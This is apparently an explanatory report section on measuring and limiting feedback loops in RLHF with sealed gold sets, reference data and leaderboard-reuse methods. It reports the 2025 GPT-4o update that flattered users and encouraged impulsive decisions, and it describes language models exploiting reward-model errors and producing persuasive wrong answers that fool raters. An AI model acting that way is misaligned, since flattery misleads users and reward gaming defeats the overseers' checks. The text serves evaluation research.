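### Why approval cannot reveal the error

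A developer who knows only the approval rate has one number that depends on three others:

approval = c × h + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of outputs that are correct, h the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve. In this invented example, raters approve 55% of version 1's outputs and 65% of version 2's. At least three explanations fit:

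| | Correct (c) | Correct outputs approved (h) | Wrong outputs approved (f) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Version 2, if its answers are better | 83% | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Version 2, if its errors are more persuasive | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Version 2, if it is worse and more persuasive | 40% | 70% | 62% | 65% |

Unexposed evaluators add a second approval rate, but it has its own unknown h and f. With verified answers, the developer can count the correct outputs to get c, then look at the ratings of the correct and wrong outputs separately to get h and f.

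### Building and sealing the set

The developer should draw a random sample of real tasks before deploying the model, because people adapt their requests to what a model does well. If users stop asking for calculations because the model gets them wrong, a later sample will contain few calculations, and the developer will miss the weakness.

Experts then answer each question separately and without a chatbot, since a model's suggestions can shift people's labels towards the model's. They need more time than ordinary raters get. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The experts should write down their evidence, so that someone can check it if a model's answer later differs from theirs. Where experts disagree, the developer keeps every answer instead of only the majority's.

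To seal the set, the developer stores it apart from the training data, limits access to a few people who do not train the model, and logs each use. Machine-learning competitions often publish the test questions and withhold only the answers. Publishing the questions is riskier with a language model, because anyone with the questions can answer them and add the results to the training data.

The developer can then use the set to test three things, which are best kept apart:

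| Tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Stored answers that the experts have marked as correct or faulty | Share of each kind that raters approve |
| Reward model | Pairs of one correct and one faulty answer | How often the correct answer scores higher |
| Language model | The questions alone | Share it answers correctly |

Combining the tests can separate a change in raters from a change in the model's errors. Suppose raters used to approve 40% of version 1's faulty answers and now approve 60% of version 2's. If they still approve 40% of version 1's, version 2's mistakes are probably more convincing. If they now approve 60% of version 1's too, the raters have become easier to fool or less careful.

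A gold set can be smaller if both versions answer the same questions. With separate questions, the developer needs about 2,350 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 64%. If both versions answer the same n questions, and version 2 gets right 8% that version 1 got wrong but gets wrong 4% that version 1 got right, the difference in accuracy has a variance of (0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²)/n, and about 580 questions are enough.

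### Frozen preferences

For questions of tone or layout, experts can only record which response they prefer. Recording their preferences in advance keeps the model from influencing them, but it also fixes the tastes they had at the time. If they liked long answers in January, a reward model that favours long answers will score well on the set for as long as the developer uses it. Raters who have since learned that short answers serve users better will disagree with the set and appear to have drifted.

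Frozen preferences also apply to fewer responses than verified answers do. If the correct dose of a drug is 20 mg, the developer can check any answer a future version of the model gives. An expert's choice between two stored responses applies only to those two, so the developer can use it to test raters and reward models but not to score a new response. Experts could instead write criteria in advance, such as "explains the main risk first". Someone would still have to decide whether a new response meets them, and the graders in *Who Validates the Validators?* reinterpreted their own criteria after seeing what a model produced.

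Disagreement among the experts limits the highest possible score. Suppose ten experts all agree on half of the pairs and split six to four on the rest. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen expert on 80% of the pairs, and no reward model can do better. If it reverses its choices on only the split pairs, its agreement falls to 70%. A developer who had stored only the majority's choices would see the same change as a fall from 100% to 50%.

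### Behaviour that the old items do not cover

A fixed set can test only the behaviour its creators thought of or happened to sample. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how quickly a model's outputs can move away from older data. While Meta was training its Llama 2 chat models, raters supplied new preferences in weekly batches to keep the reward models up to date with what the latest chat model wrote. A gold set of answers from the first batch would become outdated, just as a reward model would without new preferences. It could show that the reward model still judges early answers well, while missing its mistakes on recent ones.

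When the questions have verified answers, the developer can put the same questions to each new version of the model. Experts mark the new answers against the key, and the marked answers become new material for testing raters and reward models. This requires expert time at every release, and it does not help with behaviour that none of the questions would bring out.

OpenAI had that problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited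 sycophancy.

The update did well in most offline evaluations, which test a model on stored datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it.

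This case does not show that the model had changed its users' standards. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake, and people may simply like agreement at first. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That makes the case closer to persuasive error than to drift. More users, or users new to ChatGPT, might have approved the update just as readily.

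Items on sycophancy could have helped, such as a reckless business plan paired with an expert's judgement that a good response must point out the danger. But a developer that reports only an average can still miss a decline on these items. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test items concern sycophancy. A new version improves from 70% to 72% on the other 950 but falls from 80% to 50% on the sycophancy items. Its overall score rises from 70.5% to 70.9%. The developer therefore needs a separate result for each kind of behaviour, with enough items to make each result reliable.

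OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release checks and committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good. Developers will always learn about some new behaviour too late to include it in the current gold set. They can have people read a random sample of each version's outputs and add items for any problems they find, but these additions make scores harder to compare over time.

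### Testing against the same set too often

A developer can overfit a gold set without training on it. Suppose that 20 candidate models would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On 500 questions, chance moves a score by about 2 points in either direction. If this variation is independent across candidates, the best of them will score almost 74%, and the developer will choose it even though it is no better than the others. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the effect would usually be smaller.

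Repeated feedback can make this much worse. Someone could submit 101 lists of random answers to a gold set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then reverse all the answers in each list that scores below 50%, so that every list scores at least 50%. If they then submitted the majority answer to each question, they would get about 60% right, but the same method would get only 50% on new questions that gave no feedback. A developer who keeps every small change that raises the score does something similar more slowly, without meaning to.

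The competition platform Kaggle handles the problem by splitting its test data. Competitors see their scores on one part during the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. A developer can likewise use an open set for daily work and a sealed set only for release decisions.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to evaluate models on a holdout set, here the sealed set, more times. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's result on the training set with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. With a threshold of 3 points, it reports 82% for a model that scores 82% in training and 81% on the holdout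 set, and a figure near 80% for a model that scores 88% and 80%.

The algorithm also uses methods from differential privacy to add noise to the comparison. The noise limits how much anyone can learn about a single item from the published results, but it makes the scores less exact. The developer also needs a new holdout set when the budget runs out.

The Ladder algorithm publishes even less. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed it for competitions, where what matters is the best score so far. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this the leaderboard principle. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 2 points, four versions might get these results:

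| Version | Score on the gold set | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 74 | 74 |
| 4 | 69 | 74 |

Because the score can improve only a limited number of times, there are few possible histories of published scores, and a competitor learns little from them. If k is the number of submissions, n the number of items and η the step, with scores between 0 and 1, Blum and Hardt prove for any ε above 0 that

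P(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1)

The error here is the gap between the published score and the true performance of the best model so far. With a well-chosen step, the error after k submissions on n items is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring the logarithm, using eight times as many items halves this bound, while further submissions barely raise it. On a leaderboard that publishes every score, the error can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

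The guarantee is weak for a set of ordinary size. The formula requires about 34,000 items, even with the best choice of step, to ensure with 95% probability that the published score is within 10 points after 100 submissions. If the developer had fixed all 100 models in advance, a standard bound would require only 415. These figures allow for the most damaging sequence of submissions, and actual overfitting may be far milder. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on files from a real Kaggle competition, the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting, and the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

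The Ladder can also hide drift from a developer. Version 4 in the table is worse than version 3, but the published score does not fall. Someone outside the training team could see the actual scores and warn the team of a serious decline, though each warning would reveal some information about the set.

### Leaks and familiar items

Gold items can reach the training data through a shared folder, a published example or a contractor's notes. Raters may also paste them into a chatbot whose owner trains on conversations. To make this harder, Wen and colleagues disabled copying in the interface that showed evaluators the programs. If a tenth of the items leak and the model gets all of those right, a model whose true score is 60% will score 64%.

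Outsiders can also have access to a private set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has published only twelve of them. However, OpenAI funded the set and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch discloses in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch withholds 20 of the hardest from the company. Withholding problems is better protection than a verbal agreement, because outsiders do not have to take anyone's word for what happened in training.

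To check for leaks, the developer can write a variant of each item with different names and numbers but the same difficulty. If version 1 gets 60% on both sets, while version 2 gets 66% on the originals and 61% on the variants, most of the apparent improvement probably comes from familiarity with the items. Writing variants takes nearly as much work as writing new items, and some will be easier or harder than the originals.

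Raters may recognise gold items too, particularly if the items look different from their other work or reappear often. Suppose raters normally catch 60% of errors, but catch 90% on items they recognise as a test. If they recognise a third of the set, they will appear to catch 70%. Developers can format gold items like the rest of the work and show each one to a rater only once, though this uses up items quickly. They can also compare raters' accuracy on newly added items with accuracy on items that have circulated for months.

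### Mistakes in the answer key

FrontierMath shows that many mistakes can survive in a carefully made answer key. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers checked the flagged problems, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied reports that earlier human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

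If a faulty key rejects every correct answer, the measured score is (1 − e) × a, where e is the share of faulty items and a is the model's true accuracy. With 42% of the items faulty, a real improvement from 60% to 80% looks like one from 35% to 46%, though the better version still scores higher. That would fit the FrontierMath results. Digital Applied, citing Epoch's newsletter, reports that scores rose after the correction but models kept a similar order.

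The same article reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest problems before the correction and 72.5% after it. Errors in the key probably do not explain the whole increase. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems. If GPT-5.5 solved faulty and sound problems equally often, and the old key rejected all its correct answers to the faulty ones, its old score should have been about 45%. The remaining 10 points could come from chance or from different test settings, since Digital Applied took the two scores from different reports.

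Plausible mistakes in the answer key do more damage than random ones. In an invented set of 100 questions, the experts' key contains a tempting mistake on ten. Both versions answer 70 of the other 90 correctly. On the ten faulty items, version 1 gives the right answer eight times and repeats the experts' mistake twice. Version 2 gives the right answer once and repeats the mistake nine times.

| | Correct answers | Answers that match the key |
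|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 78 | 72 |
| Version 2 | 71 | 79 |

Version 2's measured score rose by 7 points even though its actual performance fell by 7 points. Experts can find such mistakes in the answer key by independently re-solving the items. If they check only the items that version 2 got wrong, they will find the errors that cost it points but miss those that earned it points. They should check a random sample of all items, or every item on which the two versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which answer.

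Language models can help find suspicious items, as they did at Epoch, but the model under test should not be one of them. People should make the final decision so that the key stays independent of models. If the developer has stored every version's answers, it can mark them again with the corrected key, which makes the old scores comparable with the new ones with little work beyond the review.

### When the right answer changes

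A correct answer can become outdated, for example when a medical authority changes its advice on a drug. Keeping the old answer key penalizes a model for giving the current answer, but updating the key may mean adopting a standard that the model helped to create, especially when the key contains preferences.

Scoring both versions with both keys shows how much depends on the change. In this invented example, medical advice changed between the two versions:

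| | Old key | New key |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 70% | 64% |
| Version 2 | 66% | 74% |

A developer who compared version 1's original score with version 2's new one would report a 4-point improvement. Scoring both versions with the key based on the new advice shows a 10-point improvement, while scoring both with the old key shows a 4-point decline. For medical advice, the developer can cite the published evidence and use the new key. If the key reflects a preference, the developer should take the time to find people who have not worked with the model or seen these scores, have them decide whether to change the key, and record their reasons.

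### Replacing part of the set

Leaks, errors and new behaviour all force the developer to replace items. Replacing the whole set at once breaks the link between old and new scores, so it is tempting to replace a few items each time. But the total score can then mislead. In this invented example, the developer retires 20 of 100 items and adds 20 harder ones before testing version 2:

| Items | Version 1, correct | Version 2, correct |
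|---|---|---|
| 80 retained | 58 | 62 |
| 20 retired | 12 | – |
| 20 new | 7 | 8 |

Version 1 scored 70 on the old set and version 2 scores 70 on the new one, so there seems to be no progress. If the developer also runs version 1 on the new items, it scores 65 on the new set, and version 2 is 5 points better. The developer can only do this if version 1 still works. Otherwise, only the 80 retained items can link the two sets. Those items have had the longest time to leak, so they may exaggerate the improvement.

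Raters are harder to compare in this way than models are. A developer can run last year's model on today's items, but nobody can find out how last year's raters would have judged them. To measure whether raters have become easier to fool, the developer has to keep some items for years and use them rarely. The developer can still use retired items as reference data for training, as long as they never return to the test.

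## Keeping fixed data in the retraining mix

Reference data can limit the feedback loop as well as measure it if a developer adds some to the training data in every round. Each version then learns partly from material that no earlier version influenced. The amount needed depends on how strongly people's choices affect the model and how much the model changes what people like.

### When outputs and preferences change together

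Wei and colleagues modelled both changes at once. In their model, every output belongs to one of several kinds, such as chatty or plain answers. In each round, users see K outputs from the current version and select one. The developer trains the next version on the selected outputs, mixed with reference data:

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

Here pₜ(x) is the share of kind x among the model's outputs in round t, p_ref(x) is its share of the reference data, and η is the fraction of the training data that consists of model outputs selected by users. Hₜ(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies the share of x, so it is above 1 for kinds that users favour.

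Users judge an output by its features φ(x), a list of numbers, and by the weights wₜ that they give those features. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the output's reward. With K = 2, users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, after multiplying the difference in reward by τ, which sets how sharply they discriminate. The weights then move towards the average features of the new version's outputs, φ̄(pₜ₊₁):

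wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · wₜ + β · φ̄(pₜ₊₁)

The adaptation rate β is between 0 and 1. The paper also caps the length of w at 1, but weights that start within the cap never exceed it under this rule.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are chatty and 40% are plain, and users have no preference, so each style has a weight of 0.5. Let τ be 5 and β be 0.5, with no reference data. When users compare two answers, both are chatty 36% of the time, and one is chatty and the other plain 48% of the time. Users pick the chatty answer in half of these mixed pairs, so 60% of the selected answers are chatty, and so are 60% of the next version's answers. But the weight on chattiness moves halfway from 0.5 toward 0.6, to 0.55, and the weight on plainness falls to 0.45.

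In the second round, the difference of 0.1 multiplied by 5 is 0.5, so users pick the chatty answer in 62% of mixed pairs. The chatty share rises to 36 + 0.62 × 48 = 66%, and the weight on chattiness rises to 0.60. The table adds two versions of the example in which the developer mixes in reference data, half chatty and half plain. It shows the chatty share of the outputs, with the weight in brackets.

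| | No reference data | 50% reference data | 80% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% (0.50) | 60% (0.50) | 60% (0.50) |
| After round 1 | 60% (0.55) | 55% (0.53) | 52% (0.51) |
| After round 2 | 66% (0.60) | 54% (0.53) | 51% (0.51) |
| Eventually | 100% (1.00) | 64% (0.64) | 50% (0.50) |

With 50% reference data, the outcome still depends on the starting point. If the model had begun with 60% plain answers, it would have settled at 64%. Near an even split, a small excess of one style persists if η(1 + τ/4) is above 1, where η is the share of training data that comes from users' selections. With τ = 5, every starting point therefore leads to an even split only if that share is no more than 44%.

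### Why an early favourite wins

Without reference data, selection only changes the proportions of the kinds of output the model already produces. The share of a kind with a lower reward shrinks in every round, and users' preferences move towards the kinds that remain. Wei and colleagues proved that for any kind of output there is an equilibrium in which the model produces only that kind and users prefer it. If the model and its users start close enough to one of these equilibria, and no other kind has the same features, the share of all other kinds falls geometrically towards zero.

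The winner is not necessarily better than the others. In the example, users had no preference at first, and chatty answers won because they were more common. Selection also cannot separate outputs that look the same to users. If a right answer and a wrong one are equally clear and confident, they get the same reward, so selection does not remove the wrong one.

Reference data supply every kind again in each round. Wei and colleagues proved that all starting points lead to the same equilibrium if

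η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

L_p limits how much a change in the model's outputs can alter the selected data, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences. If preferences were fixed, ηL_p < 1 would be enough; the extra term is needed because they can drift. Under the full condition, each round brings any two histories of the model and its users closer together.

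This proves that enough reference data will work, but it doesn't show how much a developer needs. With τ = 5, which Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, the condition allows only about one user-selected item in ten billion. They call the constants worst-case, and the two-style example needs far less reference data than the condition requires.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) assumes that raters have different tastes that do not change. The model also converges to a fixed point in this setting if the share of reference data is large enough, so disagreement among raters does not by itself prevent convergence.

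### Experiments with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on image and text generators without human participants. They used a classifier to recognise what each output showed, a formula to make the selections, and the equation for w to produce the drift. The experiments therefore test whether real generators behave as the theory predicts, but not whether real preferences do.

In each of the main experiment's 20 rounds, an image model produced 10,000 images and simulated users selected 5,000 of them. Each of the ten image classes started at about 10% of the output. When the developer used no reference data, airplanes rose to over 95% of the output if users initially preferred airplanes, and cats became dominant if they initially preferred cats. With 90% reference data, spread evenly over the classes, the output stayed close to an even mix in both cases. With 50%, airplanes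 still settled at around half of the output.

Preference drift played little part in these results. The simulated users began with a complete preference for one class and adapted at a rate of 0.01, so they kept at least 82% of their original preference after 20 rounds. When the researchers raised the rate to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly because users' preferences first moved towards the model's varied output. The experiment is better evidence of how repeated selection works when preferences are nearly fixed than of what happens when a model changes its users' preferences.

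GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, behaved similarly when Wei and colleagues trained it on news articles. When users preferred sports and the training mix contained no reference data, sports made up more than 90% of the output within ten rounds. Including reference data again limited the increase.

They also designed reference data to protect rare kinds of output. If users never select a kind, all of its training examples must come from the reference data. For that kind to make up a share θ of the training data, it must make up at least θ/(1 − η) of the reference data, where 1 − η is the share of training data that comes from reference. For example, if only a third of the training data is reference data, keeping each of four image classes at 8% of the training data requires each class to make up about 24% of the reference data. The costs in the table are in invented units, and some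 classes cost up to 30 times as much to collect as others.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Protected classes in the final output | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 5.9–7.7% | 41,000 |
| Even mix | 80% | 9.7–11.3% | 65,600 |
| Designed mix | 33% | 8.4–11.3% | 44,043 |

The method worked less well for text. The researchers wanted at least 15% of GPT-2's output to be world news. GPT-2 had produced only 37.5% of the share that the theory predicted, so they set the target in their calculation at 40%. The training data then contained at least 40% world news, but only 14.04% of GPT-2's output was world news. The theory assumes that a retrained model reproduces the mix in its training data exactly, and GPT-2 didn't, even when trained on reference data alone. A developer therefore has to check the model's output as well as the mix of its training data.

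### What a single equilibrium leaves open

An equilibrium that does not depend on the model's starting point can still be bad. Suppose the model gives either careful answers or confident answers that contain a mistake, and 70% of the reference answers are the confident kind. With 80% reference data and the other values unchanged, the model settles at 74% confident answers, even if its users initially preferred careful ones. Reference data keep the model's early tendencies from determining where it settles, but they also pass on the habits and mistakes of the people who wrote them.

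The theory also assumes that people come to like whatever the model produces most. Evidence from academic writing suggests that they sometimes do the opposite. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) tracked how often words that ChatGPT favours appear in the abstracts of scientific papers. "Delve" and "intricate" became less frequent after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as typical of language models. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which summarises that work, other flagged words kept becoming more frequent. Writers may have dropped the conspicuous words because they did not want to be caught using a chatbot, so the finding applies only loosely to raters.

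Still, raters who notice a model's stock phrases could grow tired of them. Their preferences would then shift from the average output towards rarer styles, which would work against lock-in. Wei and colleagues discuss two other ways people might respond. In one, the response levels off as the gap between taste and output grows. In the other, its speed depends on the situation. Preferences still move towards the model in both.

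### Which signals survive retraining

Hardt analysed a simpler loop in which the developer mixes real text with text from the latest model, and nobody selects what to keep. If generated text makes up a share λ of the training data, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real text by λ. With 80% generated text, the distance falls to about a tenth in ten rounds. Any fixed share of real text is enough for the model to end up matching that text exactly. In the model of Wei and colleagues, users' selections push the outputs away from the reference data in every round, so a small share of reference data may not be enough, and the result is a compromise between that data and the users' selections.

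The share of real text can even shrink over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares that halve each round do not.

Keeping all the old generated text makes convergence much slower, because the growing pool dilutes each new batch of real text. Suppose each round adds as much text as the pool started with, 20% of it real and 80% generated. By Hardt's formula, the distance then takes over 100,000 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value. A developer who stores everything should therefore give the reference data a fixed share of each training run, regardless of the pool's size.

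When a model influences the outcome it predicts, the developer can recover the ranking given by the stable signal by heavily penalizing large predictions or by rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that rescaling works however strong the model's influence is, provided that the influence is positive and equally strong for every item, and the first predictions are not the exact reverse of the signal. If clicks on a website depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the quality of the items, the predictions' distance from the signal, measured as the tangent of half the angle between them, falls by at least a tenth per round.

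Since only the ranking survives, a reward model could rank answers correctly and still give all of them inflated scores. "Stable" also means only that the model did not cause the signal. If raters preferred long answers or approved of persuasive errors before they saw the model, those biases are part of the stable signal, and retraining would keep them.

### Repeated RLHF with a judge that never changes

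*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the closest test of these questions on actual RLHF. Overoptimisation happens when a language model learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes, so its scores keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. Developers hope retraining the reward model on the latest answers will correct those mistakes.

Wolf and colleagues put a small language model through four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing such methods. In each round, they collected preference comparisons of the latest version's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and then trained the language model against it. They compared three ways to choose the reward model's training data: only the latest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample across all rounds that was no larger than one round's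 data.

After one round, answer quality collapsed when training moved the language model too far from its starting point. After four rounds, answer quality stayed well above that level with all three methods. Combining all the data worked best, but the gains faded after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. Starting the language model afresh each round was also safer than continuing from the previous version, because a version that had learned to exploit its reward model rarely recovered.

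Combining everything probably helps because of the amount of data rather than its age. By the fourth round, the combined set was four times as large as the latest one. At equal size, the sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons.

The results provide no evidence about drift in raters, because a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters judged the answers in place of people. Its standards were the same in every round, so old comparisons were as valid as new ones. Human raters' standards might change. Suppose that in otherwise equal pairs they choose the chatty answer 50% of the time in the first round, then 55%, 60% and 65%. A reward model trained on only the latest round would learn a preference of 65%, while one trained on all four rounds would learn 57.5%. Including the old comparisons would halve the effect of the drift, but if raters had learned that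 chatty answers served users better, it would slow the correction by the same amount.

Wolf and colleagues note that the theorem on convergence to a performatively stable model does not generally cover their procedure, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different language model. Retraining may even make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces them. Standard training ignores how current answers affect later versions of the reward model. They add a penalty that accounts for this effect, which prevented the collapse in simulations and with a language model of about a billion parameters.

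The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In small-scale tests, Gauthier and colleagues found collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and Wolf and colleagues got better results with larger reward models. Both papers assume that what people want is fixed, so neither shows what happens when the reward model's errors spread to the raters.

### Dividing a collection between training and testing

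Once a model has trained on an item, a good result on that item may show only that it remembers the answer. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers with fixed preferences and trains a reward model on 800 of them. The reward model agrees with 92% of the preferences it trained on but only 71% of the other 200. Testing it on all 1,000 pairs would give 88%, which would make it look far better than it is on new material.

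Mixing in reference data causes a second problem, even when the model memorises nothing. The developer adds the data to make the model agree with them more closely, so closer agreement shows that the training had its intended effect, but not that the answers improved.

AlpacaFarm, for example, cleanly divides its 52,000 instructions into 10,000 for the first stage of fine-tuning, 20,000 for collecting preferences, 20,000 for training against the reward model and 2,000 for validation. Wolf and colleagues used those 2,000 only for validation.

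The developer should divide the collection at random before the first training run, assigning related items as a group. If one question appears in five wordings, all five belong on the same side of the split, because a model that has trained on four of them has practically seen the fifth. Different answers to the same prompt should also stay together.

The author of an item can also matter. Suppose ten experts wrote the collection, and each has items in both the training set and the test set. The model may then do well on the test because it has learned these ten people's tastes. Reserving everything by two of the experts for the test would show whether the model has learned more than the tastes of the other eight. It would not show whether the model has learned a taste that all ten share, so the test also needs questions with verified answers.

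The size of the test set depends on the precision the developer needs, not on the size of the collection. In the earlier example, about 580 questions were enough to detect an improvement from 60% to 64% when both versions answered the same questions. A developer with 5,000 verified items could therefore reserve 600 for testing and train on the other 4,400. A developer with only 800 would do better to keep most of them for testing and find other material for training. Reference data for training do not need an answer key for every item. The developer can use good answers that people wrote without a chatbot, or ratings from before the model's release, and can reuse them in every round.

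Whether data counts as used also depends on what the developer is testing. If the developer has trained a reward model on the original ratings of version 1's stored outputs, the developer can no longer use those outputs to test it. The outputs can still serve as anchor outputs for human raters, provided the raters do not see the original scores.
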